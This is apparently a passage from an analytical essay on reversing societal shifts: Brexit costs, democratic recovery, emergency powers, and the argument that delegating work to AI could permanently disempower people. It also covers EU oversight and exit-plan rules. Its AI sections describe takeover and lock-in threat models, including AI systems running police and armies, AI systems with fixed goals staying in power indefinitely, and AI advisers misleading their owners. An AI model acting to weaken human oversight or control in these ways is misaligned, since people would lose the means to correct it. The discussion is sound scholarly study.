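The difference between a 7% loss and a 4% loss grows as the losses accumulate over the years. If the loss grew evenly from nothing in mid-2016 to 7% at the end of 2025, Britain has lost about a third of one year's output in total. If it grew to 4%, the total is about a fifth.

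Some of the cost of Brexit came early. The pound fell by about 8% against the dollar the day after the vote to leave. Traders had already priced in a 25% chance of that result, Nicholas Bloom said in EconoFact's *Lessons from a Decade into Brexit* (2026), so the fall reflected only three quarters of the effect they expected. That implies a full effect of nearly 11%. Bloom and colleagues found that forecasts from the time were fairly accurate for the first few years but underestimated the loss over a decade.

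They attribute the loss partly to years of uncertainty and to the time managers spent preparing for rules that kept changing. This suggests that a reversal can be expensive because it takes a long time. But leaving overnight would have had costs too, since firms would have faced new customs checks with no time to prepare. The estimates also combine the one-off cost of leaving with the lasting cost of trading from outside, so they do not show how much the change itself cost. They also leave out any value voters placed on making their own laws, which was the main reason many of them gave for voting to leave.

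### How often lost democracy returns

Elected leaders who weaken democracy today usually do it gradually and by legal means. They might take control of public broadcasting first, then the courts, and then the body that runs elections. Political scientists call a substantial loss of democracy "autocratization". They can measure it with the Electoral Democracy Index, which runs from 0 to 1. The Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem) Institute at the University of Gothenburg compiles the index from experts' ratings of every country's institutions.

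In *When Autocratization is Reversed*, Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues (2024) looked for every episode between 1900 and 2022 in which a country's democracy score fell by at least 0.10. They counted an episode as a turnaround if the score then rose by at least as much, starting within five years of the end of the fall. Of the 204 finished episodes, 98 (48%) turned around. Of the 46 since the mid-1990s, 32 (70%) did. In the published version (2025), which adds a year of data, the shares are 52% and 73%.

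In 91 of these 98 recoveries, the country's final score was above its original score or within 0.10 of it, which the researchers count as a complete recovery. On average, the decline took 2.9 years, the score then stayed low for 2.4 years, and the recovery took 3.7 years. The low period and the recovery together therefore lasted about twice as long as the decline.

The 70% figure could easily change, because it leaves out 40 episodes still under way in 2022. The share since the mid-1990s would be 37% if none of those turned around and 84% if they all did. The finished episodes may also overstate how often declines are reversed, because a decline that is stopped early enters the count sooner than one that drags on.

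#### The reply that recoveries do not last

Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr (2025), in *The Myth of Democratic Resilience*, argue that a recovery should count only if it lasts. Among countries that went from democracy to authoritarian rule and back, they found that about 80% of those that recovered before 1994 kept their restored level of democracy for five years. Since 1994, only Malawi and Mali have done so, and both stopped being democracies in the sixth year.

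The paper's percentages do not match its case counts. It counts 21 recoveries since 1994, but five of these ended in 2022, too recently to tell whether they would last. Excluding them leaves two lasting recoveries out of 16, or 12.5%. Even if all five lasted, the share would be only a third. The paper's main point still holds after the correction, though it rests on very few countries.

The two groups of researchers use the same index and could both be right. An imaginary country shows how.

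| Year | Score | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | The decline begins |
| 3 | 0.45 | The country is no longer a democracy |
| 9 | 0.68 | The recovery ends |
| 13 | 0.61 | The score has slipped again |

Nord and colleagues would count this as a turnaround, because 0.68 is within 0.10 of the original 0.70. Bianchi and colleagues would count it as a failure, because the score then fell by 0.07 within five years, which is more than the 0.05 they allow. Nord and colleagues would consider that fall too small to be a new decline. Both groups would still class the country as a democracy in year 13, because its score is above their threshold of about 0.5.

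The results also depend on which countries are counted. More than half of the 98 turnarounds began in countries that were already authoritarian, and the total includes European countries freed from German occupation in 1945. Bianchi and colleagues leave out countries that never became democracies. They also object to treating liberation from an occupying army as the same kind of event as the defeat of an elected leader who has spent years weakening the courts.

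Countries that swing back and forth widen the gap further. Argentina had three turnarounds between 1950 and 1974, and a military coup followed each within about two years. All three count as successes under the first approach, but as failures if the test is whether democracy lasted.

According to a policy brief by V-Dem (2025), 54% of the democracies that broke down over the previous thirty years recovered in a turnaround. If one in eight of those recoveries lasted five years, about 7% of the broken democracies returned and stayed at their restored level for that long. This estimate is rough because the two findings cover slightly different sets of countries, but it is far below 70%.

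#### Why recoveries fail

The first of three reasons Bianchi and colleagues give is that people and laws from the authoritarian period stay in place. In Poland, the Law and Justice party filled the constitutional court with its own judges after 2015. After the party lost power in 2023, the court and a president allied with the party blocked many of the new government's reforms. The new government could follow the rules and move slowly, or it could break them to remove the judges quickly, which would weaken the respect for the law that it wanted to restore.

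A new government may also want to keep the powers it inherits. Hakainde Hichilema won Zambia's presidency in 2021 after his predecessor had imprisoned him, and he began by repealing the law against insulting the president. His government later stopped opposition parties from organising and passed an intrusive law on cybercrime. Nord and colleagues had opened their paper with Zambia as an example of a democratic turnaround, but V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2026* listed it as becoming less democratic again.

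The third reason is that foreign governments now put less pressure on authoritarian leaders and spend less on supporting democracy abroad. This would help explain why recoveries before 1994 lasted longer, but so would the fact that many of them followed wars or short coups.

Other researchers are more hopeful. *Democratic Backsliding and Recovery* (Chong and Gradstein) studies 202 countries and finds that autocracies are not much more durable than democracies after adjusting for period and country. *Unity makes strength* (Panzano and Tomini, 2026) examines 69 declines that began in democracies after 2000. Democracy tended to survive where courts or officials resisted, opposition parties worked together, and people protested peacefully. One kind of resistance alone was less reliable. But some democracies survived without much resistance, and strong resistance may partly reflect institutions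 that were already healthy.

#### Is there a point of no return?

According to the V-Dem brief, reversing a democratic decline is close to impossible after a decade. The brief reports that, with the possible exception of Bolivia, no democracy has broken down and then returned to its old level after a decline that lasted more than ten years.

The definition of a turnaround may explain part of this result, because it leaves slow returns to democracy out of the total. Chile lost its democracy in a coup in 1973 and regained it in 1990. Because the military regime was stable for so long, the five-year rule counts the return as a new democratization, not a recovery. Argentina's last dictatorship lasted from 1976 to 1983 and misses the limit by one year.

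A long delay still did great harm to people living under these regimes, and it probably made recovery harder. Nord and colleagues suggest that a short coup is easier to undo than a gradual takeover, because parliament and the courts can resume their work before staff leave and routines disappear. In the seven cases where countries recovered only partly, the decline had lasted 5.6 years on average, about twice as long as usual. The yearly loss was about the same as in the other cases, at roughly 0.08, so the length of the decline seems to have mattered more than its speed.

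### Do governments give back emergency powers?

In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economist Robert Higgs argued that some shifts of power go only one way. During a war or a depression, a government takes on new powers and spends more. When the crisis ends, it gives up only some of those powers, so it enters the next crisis with more power than it had before the last one. Economists call this the ratchet effect, after a wheel that can turn in only one direction.

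Higgs gave several reasons why emergency measures often outlast the emergency. New agencies have staff and clients who want to keep them. Courts that approve a power in an emergency create a precedent for using it later. People also get used to the new arrangement and stop seeing it as exceptional. In 1943, for example, the US government began requiring employers to deduct income tax from wages to help pay for the Second World War, and employers still do this today. After the September 2001 attacks, Congress passed a short resolution authorising force against those responsible, and presidents were still relying on it more than twenty years later.

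Spending fits the thesis less well. US federal spending rose from about 10% of GDP in 1940 to over 40% in 1944, then fell to about 11% by 1948. It rose again in the 1950s and stayed higher, but that increase was a response to the Cold War, and later growth came largely from pensions and health care that voters supported in peacetime.

Governments have also given up powers over people's daily lives. The United States ended most wartime price controls in 1946. Britain introduced identity cards in 1939 and kept them after the war. A motorist named Clarence Willcock refused to show his to a policeman, and in 1951 the court hearing his case criticised the police for still demanding the cards. The government abolished them the next year. During the Covid-19 pandemic, governments closed schools and told people to stay at home, and most had lifted these restrictions within about three years.

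Higgs could reply that each crisis left something behind, but almost any crisis does, so the claim that powers are never fully returned is nearly impossible to disprove. It would also hold whether a government kept one minor tax rule or martial law, so we learn little from it about how much power remains. There is more support for the weaker claim that governments tend to give back powers that are expensive or that annoy many people every day, and to keep those that people rarely notice, such as tax deductions from wages.

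### What the successful reversals shared

In many of these cases, an alternative had survived, something exposed the drawbacks of the existing arrangement, and someone had the authority to end it.

| Case | Surviving alternative | What made the cost visible | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colbert County's waste collection | Other places that ran their own | Rising bills | County commissioners |
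| German gas | Other suppliers and neighbours' ports | The war in Ukraine | Russia's government |
| Brexit | Parliament and the courts, but few trade negotiators | No single event | Voters, then Parliament |
| Zambia's 2021 election | An opposition party and a working vote | Repression and a debt crisis | Voters |
| British identity cards | Ordinary policing without cards | A court case | Ministers |

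These cases fit the three conditions imperfectly. No sudden shock preceded Brexit, and many voters objected to the loss of national control rather than to a visible financial cost. In the German case, the people with authority had decided against a reversal. Zambia met all three conditions, but its recovery began to fail within a few years.

Five examples also cannot show which condition matters most, because most of them met all three. To learn what happens when one is missing, researchers would need to study failed attempts to go back, which are as easy to overlook here as they are with automated systems. The surveys of local services and the data on democracy are better evidence because they include arrangements that nobody reversed. They support the importance of surviving institutions, but they cover subjects as different as rubbish collection and elections.

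It is easier to say now that Germany had alternatives to Russian gas than it was in March 2022, when the chancellor and the head of BASF, the country's largest chemicals company, said it had none. Both knew the industry far better than most of their critics. They may have been sincere, but BASF had a strong interest in keeping its cheap gas. The people who run an arrangement are often the main source of information about whether anyone could do without it, and ending it may be the only way to be sure they are wrong.

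## Whether AI weakens the means by which people reverse a shift

In 2025 a union helped 45 workers at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia keep their jobs, and in 2021 Zambia's voters removed a president who had imprisoned his rival. Both reversals depended on people having some power over those they opposed. The bank still had calls for staff to answer, and Zambian officials counted the votes and let the winner take office. Handing work to AI could weaken people's power to demand the work back, which may make it different from buying Russian gas or hiring a waste contractor.

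### The argument for irreversibility

Kulveit and colleagues make the fullest case that this could happen. Their argument has five premises:

1. Institutions serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers.
2. AI reduces that need by doing the same work more cheaply or better.
3. As the need falls, strikes, boycotts, votes and refusals to obey orders lose their force.
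4. The economy, the state and culture do not reliably correct one another.
5. Firms and countries that hold back lose ground to those that do not.

If all five hold strongly enough, people could lose their influence one step at a time and lack the means to regain it when they want it back. Companies and governments could bring this about just by continuing to follow their own interests, without any AI system plotting against anyone. Kulveit and colleagues believe people can still prevent this outcome.

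Kulveit and colleagues distinguish deliberate influence, such as voting, from influence that nobody intends. For example, a café serves coffee its customers like because they have money to spend, and most of them have money because somebody needs their work. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that, at least for governments, this unintended influence may matter more than elections. It is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

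The first premise needs a qualification, because being needed gives people power only if they can withhold what others need. Plantation owners in the American South depended on enslaved people's work, but this gave the enslaved people no rights. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that even the cruellest regimes had to keep their workers alive and their soldiers loyal, and that a regime with AI workers and soldiers would not face those limits.

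### When it becomes too late

The AI researcher Paul Christiano described a similar slow failure in his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*. He argued that machine learning makes it easier to achieve goals that people can measure, and that these goals gradually diverge from what people want. For example, a police force might reduce reported crime without making anyone safer. Christiano thought there might never be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong.

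Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, argued in 2020 that the date to worry about is the day people trying to reduce the danger from AI can no longer do much about it, rather than the day AI takes over, which could come years later. He was writing about people who work on AI risk, but the same reasoning applies to a society that wants to take decisions back from AI systems.

The point of no return could pass unnoticed. Suppose, for example, that the share of remaining workers willing to join a general strike equals the share of work that AI already does. As automation spreads, opposition grows, but less human work is left to withhold.

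| Work done by AI | Remaining workers willing to strike | Output a strike would stop |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 9% |
| 30% | 30% | 21% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 70% | 70% | 21% |
| 90% | 90% | 9% |

If the government gives way only when a strike stops at least 20% of output, a strike can succeed while AI does between about 28% and 72% of the work. Once AI does more than about 72%, a strike fails, even though at that point people still do more than a quarter of the work and most of them are willing to strike.

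A slower shift gives people more time to reverse it. If AI takes over 2% of all work each year, the opportunity lasts about 22 years, but at 10% a year it lasts only four and a half. A movement that needs six years to organise would have time only in the first case.

The illustration unrealistically assumes that every job matters equally. If the work that AI cannot do is essential, the few people who do it could stop everything else, and their power might grow as automation spreads. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified diagram, inspired by economists' simulations, in which wages rise during the early stages of automation and then collapse before AI can do everything. Workers in such an economy would have the most bargaining power while their wages were high, which is also when they would feel the least need to use it, because high wages could wrongly suggest that they were safe.

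### States that live on oil

No country has yet replaced most of its workers with AI, but the governments of what political scientists call rentier states already get most of their money from something other than their citizens' work. A government that sells oil, for example, can keep taxes low and pay for the loyalty of the army and the wealthy. Kulveit and colleagues use rentier states to show how a government becomes less responsive when it depends less on its people.

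Researchers dispute whether oil has this effect. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), by the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, argued that earlier studies had mistaken other differences between countries for an effect of oil. A country might have both oil and a dictator for unrelated historical reasons. Haber and Menaldo therefore followed countries over time, with data going back as far as 1800, and found no sign that resource wealth made them less democratic. In eight of 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals, more resource income went with less democracy. In 19 it went with more democracy, and the other 26 showed no clear pattern.

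Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and agreed with this finding for the years before the 1970s. They pointed out that most of those years provide little evidence, because no country produced even $100 of oil per person before 1918 and only four did in 1949. Foreign companies also kept most of the profit. Governments then nationalised their oil industries, and by one estimate governments' share of the profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974.

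From 1940 to 1980, countries with and without significant oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without it did so at more than twice the rate of those with it. When Andersen and Ross counted only countries with at least $500 of oil per person as producers, the rate for non-producers was five times the rate for producers. If a dictatorship without oil had a 4% chance of becoming a democracy each year, its chance over twenty years would be about 56%. With half that yearly chance, it would be about 33%, and with a fifth, about 15%.

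Andersen and Ross also objected to comparing oil countries mainly with their own past. Suppose an oil country's democracy score rises from 20 to 35 out of 100 while similar countries without oil rise from 20 to 55. Oil would look harmless or even helpful if we compared the country only with its own past, but the comparison with similar countries suggests that oil held it back. Oil countries did become more democratic after the mid-1970s, but the rest of the world democratized faster and to a greater extent.

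The average effect on democracy scores was less dramatic. In one of Andersen and Ross's models, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowered a country's score by one point out of 100 over five years if the effect began in 1980, and by 4.7 points if it began in 1984. They think these figures are too low because the model combines dictatorships with democracies, and other studies found that oil had no effect on democracies on average. They also admit that they cannot prove nationalisation caused the change.

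Later research mostly supports them. Lall found the same pattern after handling gaps in the data more carefully. *The Political Resource Curse* (2014), which covers 166 countries, found that dictatorships were more likely to survive when they depended more on resource revenue. Ross (2015) reviewed the field and concluded that there is robust evidence that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer, though he had taken part in the debate he was reviewing. Bergougui and Murshed (2020) are more cautious. In their study of 100 developing countries, oil appeared to have a harmful effect when they did not account for earlier institutions that promote democracy.

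Oil seems to affect countries that are already democratic much less. Caselli and Tesei, in *Resource Windfalls, Political Regimes, and Political Stability*, found that sudden resource income had no effect on democracies and almost none on the most firmly established dictatorships, but made moderately established dictatorships more authoritarian. Guyana is a recent test because it discovered an enormous amount of oil while holding competitive elections. Swenson and Schmoll, in *Ballots over Barrels*, conclude that the oil has not fundamentally transformed the country's politics.

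This evidence supports only part of the first premise. A government that doesn't need its people's taxes can more easily refuse them rights they have never had, but people who already have a vote usually seem to keep it. Gradual disempowerment would require overcoming established democracies as well as preserving dictatorships.

The comparison with oil states may also understate the danger from AI. Oil revenue can replace taxes, but even the richest oil state still needs people to serve as soldiers and officials, and AI might replace those people too.

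Who receives the money also matters. Before the 1970s, oil was valuable but foreign companies took most of the profit, and Andersen and Ross found no strong evidence that oil held back democracy in that period. By analogy, a state that owns its AI companies or taxes them heavily would be more like a modern oil state than one where private firms keep the profits. This complicates proposals to protect people by taxing AI and sharing out the proceeds. But leaving the money with the firms wouldn't restore workers' bargaining power either, and it would give the firms more to spend on lobbying.

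### Votes and property without economic leverage

Pensioners show that people can keep political power without doing paid work. Many receive more from the government than they pay in tax, and politicians still hesitate to cut pensions because pensioners vote in large numbers. However, workers also have reasons to support pensions, since they have retired relatives and most expect to retire themselves. It is less certain that votes would protect people if hardly anyone worked.

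A vote also has no effect unless officials and soldiers accept the result. In August 1991, senior Soviet officials tried to seize power, but elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could weaken this protection by letting a government run its police and army with fewer people who might refuse orders.

The protection could weaken long before AI replaces every soldier, because each person a coup no longer needs is one fewer who could stop it by refusing to take part. Suppose a coup needs 20 commanders to obey, and each has a 90% chance of obeying, whatever the others do. The chance that all 20 obey is only 12%. If AI reduces the number of commanders needed to three, the chance that all of them obey rises to 73%. These figures are only an illustration, because real commanders influence one another.

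Property might protect people who cannot earn wages, because shareholders in AI companies would receive part of the profits and could vote at company meetings. But people can grow richer and still lose influence if others' wealth grows faster. Suppose a family owns 1% of a country's wealth, and its fortune grows by 3% a year while the country's total wealth grows by 10%. After thirty years the family is more than twice as rich, but its share has fallen to about 0.14%. Kulveit and colleagues cite an essay by Beren Millidge, who points out that England's landed aristocrats lost power to industrial entrepreneurs in this way, despite starting from a strong position.

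The family could avoid this by investing in whatever grows fastest, but people who have only their labor to sell have nothing to invest. Owners also need to know what their companies are doing. Christiano imagined investors who try to use their profits to change the world while their advisers mislead them about the results. The owners of AI companies would also still depend on the state, because courts have to enforce property rights.

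### Whether one institution can correct another

If companies stop needing workers, voters could ask the government to tax the companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this would only move the problem from the economy to the government. A family that earns $60,000 and pays $10,000 in tax helps fund the government. If the same family loses its jobs and receives a $40,000 grant, it depends on the government and has little to withhold in a dispute. The grant may still be a good idea, since the alternative could be poverty, but the family would have to rely more on its vote because it would have lost its other means of pressure.

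They also argue that a government with the power to protect people from manipulative AI content would have more power over what people read. Giving voters more direct control over the government, they add, would help less if AI systems had already shaped what those voters believed.

Kulveit and colleagues use the tobacco industry to show how economic power can influence politics and culture. For decades, cigarette companies lobbied governments and used advertising to make smoking attractive. But the example also supports the view that other institutions can eventually counter that power. Researchers established that smoking causes cancer, courts forced companies to release internal documents, and governments raised taxes and restricted advertising. Smoking among American adults fell from about 42% in 1965 to under 12% in 2022.

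The correction took more than half a century, and many smokers died in the meantime. It also relied on scientists, judges and officials who could do their jobs without the tobacco industry. If researchers and courts came to depend on AI from a few companies, they might find it harder to challenge those companies.

### Countries that hold back

Competition between governments could discourage a country from limiting delegation to AI, even if its voters and politicians want to. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments that rely on people for defence and economic planning to lose power to those that rely on AI. If only some countries protect their people's influence, the countries where people have the least influence may have the most powerful economies.

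How quickly this happens depends on how much growth a cautious country gives up. If it grows by 2% a year and a rival that starts at the same size grows by 5%, the rival's economy would be twice as large as the cautious country's after about 24 years. If the rival grew by 10%, it would take about nine years.

A country can fall behind economically without losing its independence. New Zealand has a tiny fraction of China's output and still makes its own laws. Falling behind is more dangerous for a country with a hostile neighbour, especially if AI gives the neighbour a large military advantage. Such a country might automate its defences even if its voters object.

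The pressure is also much weaker for some decisions than for others. A country that keeps people in charge of benefit appeals or criminal trials decides them more slowly and spends more on them, but it seems unlikely to lose a war as a result. The premise that anyone who holds back will lose ground is therefore most convincing for weapons and for industries that compete internationally, and it gives governments little reason to automate everything.

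Jedlička adds that countries probably won't all follow the same path, because their institutions differ. He expects the European Union, with its strong labour protections and stricter AI laws, to cope with job losses better than the United States, and thinks the Chinese Communist Party can control how companies use AI. These differences could preserve alternatives of the kind that helped many of the historical reversals. However, Kulveit and colleagues would say that the differences will last only as long as the cautious countries can sustain them.

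### Whether people would resist

Jedlička objects that *Gradual Disempowerment* leaves out organised resistance, and he gives examples from history. English textile workers known as Luddites broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. He sees early signs of similar resistance in screenwriters' strikes, hunger strikes against AI development, and attempts to sabotage AI models by corrupting their training data.

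Jedlička thinks resistance to AI could become stronger than earlier movements because many of the workers it threatens are highly skilled and may be better at organising. People also dislike losing freedoms they value, and sometimes fight to restore them. They may act on their fears before AI can do most jobs. He calls a sudden social upheaval of this kind a "social singularity". Fear of an AI takeover might lead people to prevent it, much as a rumour that a bank will fail can lead depositors to withdraw their money.

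Resistance can fail. The British government sent soldiers against the Luddites and made machine-breaking punishable by death, and factories kept mechanising. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct impact of the Luddites and the Swing Riots was often short-lived. He also expects some people to defend AI, including employees of AI companies and users attached to AI companions. He adds that a government that crushes an uprising may strengthen the existing order and delay change for decades.

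Jedlička's criticism is not quite fair on one point, because Kulveit and colleagues do briefly discuss protest. They argue that a government with advanced AI could predict unrest and stop it before it became effective. Their best reply to Jedlička is that resistance must succeed while people still have something to withhold. A strike by screenwriters, for example, can stop a film only while the studio needs screenwriters. Jedlička suggests that the gradual scenario might unfold for a long time before a sudden revolt interrupted it. If the studio no longer needed screenwriters by then, their strike would fail.

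His critique therefore gives reason to think permanent disempowerment is less likely, but does not rule it out. He says that past societies' success in correcting mistakes may reflect survivorship bias, since the societies that failed to do so are no longer around. He also accepts that people could permanently lose control of AI even if they coexisted with it peacefully.

Jan Kulveit had already responded to some other objections in a 2025 essay, *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, complaining that people often answer the argument by moving the problem somewhere else. Someone worried about the economy says that the state will fix it, and someone worried about the state says that culture or future AI systems will. The complaint is reasonable against vague answers, but it does not refute specific ones. For example, people can try a law that requires a person to decide benefit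 appeals and see whether it works.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, raised a different objection in a comment on the paper. He doubted that people would lose their influence in this way if developers could make each AI system follow its designers' intentions at little extra cost. He argued that people could then ask loyal AI advisers whether they were losing influence, and have the advisers help them keep it.

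Kulveit and colleagues think loyal AI systems would not be enough. In the earlier example of two competing banks, a perfectly loyal adviser to either bank would recommend automating, and both banks would end up worse off. Loyal AI could also help solve this problem by suggesting that the banks ask a regulator to require loan officers at both, but only if the people it advised had the power to get such a rule passed.

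### Institutions that stop changing

Even if people lost their influence, they might hope to regain it later, because no regime has lasted forever. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman challenged this hope in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022). AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do. They argue that it could remove the usual causes of institutional change:

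- Leaders die, and their successors want different things. An AI system with fixed goals could stay in charge indefinitely.
- Values drift as each generation reinterprets the last. An institution could keep exact digital copies of the AI systems that first interpreted its goals, and consult them whenever a new question arose.
- Officials and soldiers become disloyal. AI systems could do their work, and the institution could test them for loyalty and replace any that failed.

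An institution's goals can last in digital form because computers can compare copies and repair the damaged ones. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of damage every year. A single copy has a 37% chance of surviving a century intact. If the institution keeps five copies and repairs them every year to match the majority, the chance that most of them are damaged in the same year is about one in 100,000. The goals would then have about a 90% chance of surviving for 10,000 years.

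The calculation assumes that copies fail independently. If all five contain the same flaw, comparing them will not reveal it. An institution may also preserve its goals perfectly and still lack the skill to achieve them when circumstances change.

Finnveden and colleagues claim that such an institution would be technically possible, not that one is likely to be built. It would need AI that can do almost every important job, including research and defence, and a reliable way to make the AI pursue the chosen goals. It would also need enough power to defeat or prevent every serious rival, which it might have if the major powers agreed to create it. If any of these were missing, something outside the institution could still force it to change.

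Before *AGI and Lock-in* appeared, Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* named lock-in as one of the weakest points in the blog's own argument about AI's importance. The post called the blog's earlier discussion of societies that stay stable for billions of years "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that no in-depth technical report supported it. *AGI and Lock-in* filled in much of the reasoning, but it had no example of such an institution to study.

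Permanent lock-in is quite different from gradual disempowerment, in which everyone loses control through competition and people may be unable to change course because nobody is in charge. Lock-in requires somebody to win the competition or end it by agreement. A world government strong enough to stop countries from racing to automate could protect people from gradual disempowerment but make permanent lock-in possible.

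AI could prevent an ordinary reversal without preserving an institution for thousands of years. A dictatorship that lasted eighty years instead of forty could outlive everyone who remembered how to run a court or an election without the regime. Partial versions of the mechanisms in *AGI and Lock-in* might be enough to keep it in power that long. For instance, AI surveillance could help a ruler find disloyal officials long before AI could do the officials' jobs.

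### How AI could make reversal easier

AI could also strengthen some of the means people use to take decisions back. A regulator with ten inspectors cannot read a million loan refusals, but it could use AI to search them for suspicious patterns and pick a few hundred for the inspectors to examine. In the Robodebt scandal, people won appeals one at a time while the scheme continued. With software that compared their cases, lawyers might have seen sooner that the debts came from the same faulty calculation.

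AI may also help people agree on what to do. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler et al., 2024) tested an AI mediator on groups of people in Britain who disagreed about political questions. The AI read their opinions and drafted a statement for the group to endorse. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and their views moved closer together. The advantage was modest, and nobody in the experiment had power to lose, so the result does not show that a union and an employer would agree more easily with an AI mediator.

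Kulveit and colleagues suggest better tools for forecasting the effects of policies, and AI delegates that would represent people's interests in negotiations too fast or complex for people to follow. The client still makes the decision if the delegate only informs them. But a delegate that bargains and signs agreements on its own is making decisions for its client, and people would need some way to check that it still represents them.

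AI can help train new loan officers, and it can also keep a better record than the makers of Fogbank did. A bank could save the explanations its lending system generates for thousands of decisions, though these may mislead trainees if they don't accurately describe how the system reached those decisions.

The same tools can also help governments and companies resist a reversal. Software that finds patterns in wrongful refusals can also identify people organising a protest, and a company can use AI to answer every complaint with a persuasive letter. Whether AI helps people reverse a shift depends partly on who can afford it and who controls the data. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, for example, each victim knew about their own debt, but only the government had all the records.

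### What could happen before AI does most human work

Much of the argument applies only to an economy in which AI does nearly all the work. In 2026 companies and governments still depended heavily on people. Kulveit and colleagues put consumer spending at around 70% of US GDP, and most consumers pay for it with wages. Individual income and payroll taxes supply more than four fifths of US federal revenue, though some of the income tax comes from investment income.

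| Means of pressure | At 2026 levels of delegation | If AI did nearly all work |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | Strong where employers still need the workers | Almost no effect |
| Withholding taxes or spending | Governments and firms depend on people's wages | Depends on what people own or the state pays them |
| Voting | Officials and soldiers can insist on the result | Few people left to insist on it |
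| Refusing orders | Weaker in offices that have automated decisions | Gone if AI also runs the police and army |

On this evidence, no country was close to losing the means to reverse a shift in 2026. Widespread use of AI for advice didn't change that, because an employer whose staff use AI still needs them.

Some parts of the argument do not require nearly complete automation. AI companies can lobby against regulation once they have enough money. Students can avoid a profession because they expect AI to replace it. An official's power to refuse can disappear from one office while the rest of the government still depends on people.

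Robodebt is an example of the last of these, and it used only simple arithmetic. Staff had previously checked differences between the tax office's figures and a person's reported earnings before demanding money, and they could stop and ask for payslips if the figures did not prove a debt. The government automated that step and sent out far more demands, while Australia kept its elections, its unions and the courts that eventually ended the scheme.

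## Measures that keep delegation reversible

An organisation that wants to be able to return decisions to people usually has to pay for that option before it knows whether it will need it. Airlines, hospitals and banks have long done this, though mostly with technology other than AI.

### The right to override

The European Union's AI Act gives people a right to override "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that score individuals for credit or decide who gets public benefits. Article 14 requires suppliers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, watch for faults and stay aware of the danger of relying on them too much. Overseers must also be able to ignore or reverse any result and stop the system safely. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with suitable competence, training and authority.

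Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026. An EU law has postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

A right to override an AI system's decisions lets people correct individual mistakes and costs little, but it doesn't preserve their ability to work without the system. Suppose an AI system decides 144 loan applications a day at a bank, and the bank's one remaining loan officer can decide twelve. She can overturn any refusal she reads, but if she stops the system, the backlog grows by 132 applications a day. Article 14 doesn't require the bank to employ anyone else who could do the work. Yao argues that refusing to use AI preserves people's agency only if they can still act afterwards, and that an opt-out isn't meaningful if it leads to delay or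 worse service.

The EU also has a voluntary code for companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Its safety chapter lists characteristics that can contribute to a risk being systemic, including effects that are difficult or impossible to reverse. Companies must look for systemic risks before major decisions such as releasing a new model, and repeat the process until the risks are acceptable, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They must also report within two days if a model has caused a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, according to the law firm BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

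The code applies to companies that build models, and its reporting rule covers sudden events. It would not require a bank to report the gradual loss of its loan officers, even when the last one retires.

### Tested exit plans

An exit plan addresses the cost and confusion of leaving a system in a hurry. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to have one for technology suppliers that support critical or important functions. Firms must be able to leave without disrupting their business or harming the service to clients. They must test their plans sufficiently, and their contracts must oblige the supplier to keep providing its services through a transition period.

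The European Central Bank's guidance on cloud services (ECB, 2025) recommends that before a service goes live, a bank write an exit plan listing the main steps, the skills they need, and a rough estimate of time and cost. Experts should then review the plan on paper, staff should walk through their tasks, and the bank should periodically test the most critical steps. Someone who did not write the plan should check whether it is feasible. The guidance is not binding, but it is fairly cheap to follow because most of the cost is staff time.

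DORA lets a firm plan to move its work to another supplier instead of bringing it in-house. A bank could therefore satisfy the rule with a plan to replace one AI lending system with another. Banks seem to find switching suppliers much easier than taking work back in-house. In the ECB's *Outsourcing register* (2024), 109 large banks listed 10,427 contracts with outside suppliers for critical functions. They rated 5% of the contracts as impossible to move to another supplier and 20% as impossible to take back in-house.

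A year later, banks described 82% of such functions as difficult or impossible to move to another supplier, and 95% of those (about 78% of the total) as also difficult or impossible to bring back in-house, according to the ECB's *Outsourcing trends in the banking sector* (2025). These figures cover all kinds of outsourcing at the end of 2023, before DORA applied, so they don't show whether the law has reduced the problem. Earlier EU guidelines had also asked for exit plans, among other things, and banks admitted that 12% of their critical contracts did not comply with those guidelines.

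Even a tested plan can fail if many firms have to use theirs at once. Half of the banks' spending on critical outside services went to only 30 suppliers. If a large one failed, its customers would all turn to the same few rivals. Partly for this reason, DORA also puts the most important technology suppliers under direct European supervision. Regulators named the first 19 in November 2025, according to Banco de España's *Supervision of critical ICT third-party providers*.

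### Practice without the system

An exit plan that relies on people works only if those people can still do the job. To maintain their skills, US airline pilots practise flying without automation in simulators, and they must have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. Since 2013, the Federal Aviation Administration has also encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand on ordinary flights when conditions are suitable.

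There is good evidence that recent practice matters for manual flying skill. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann had 126 airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand in a simulator. Short-haul pilots, who land far more often, flew more accurately than long-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying experience. The pilots were not randomly assigned to short-haul or long-haul fleets, so other differences may have contributed.

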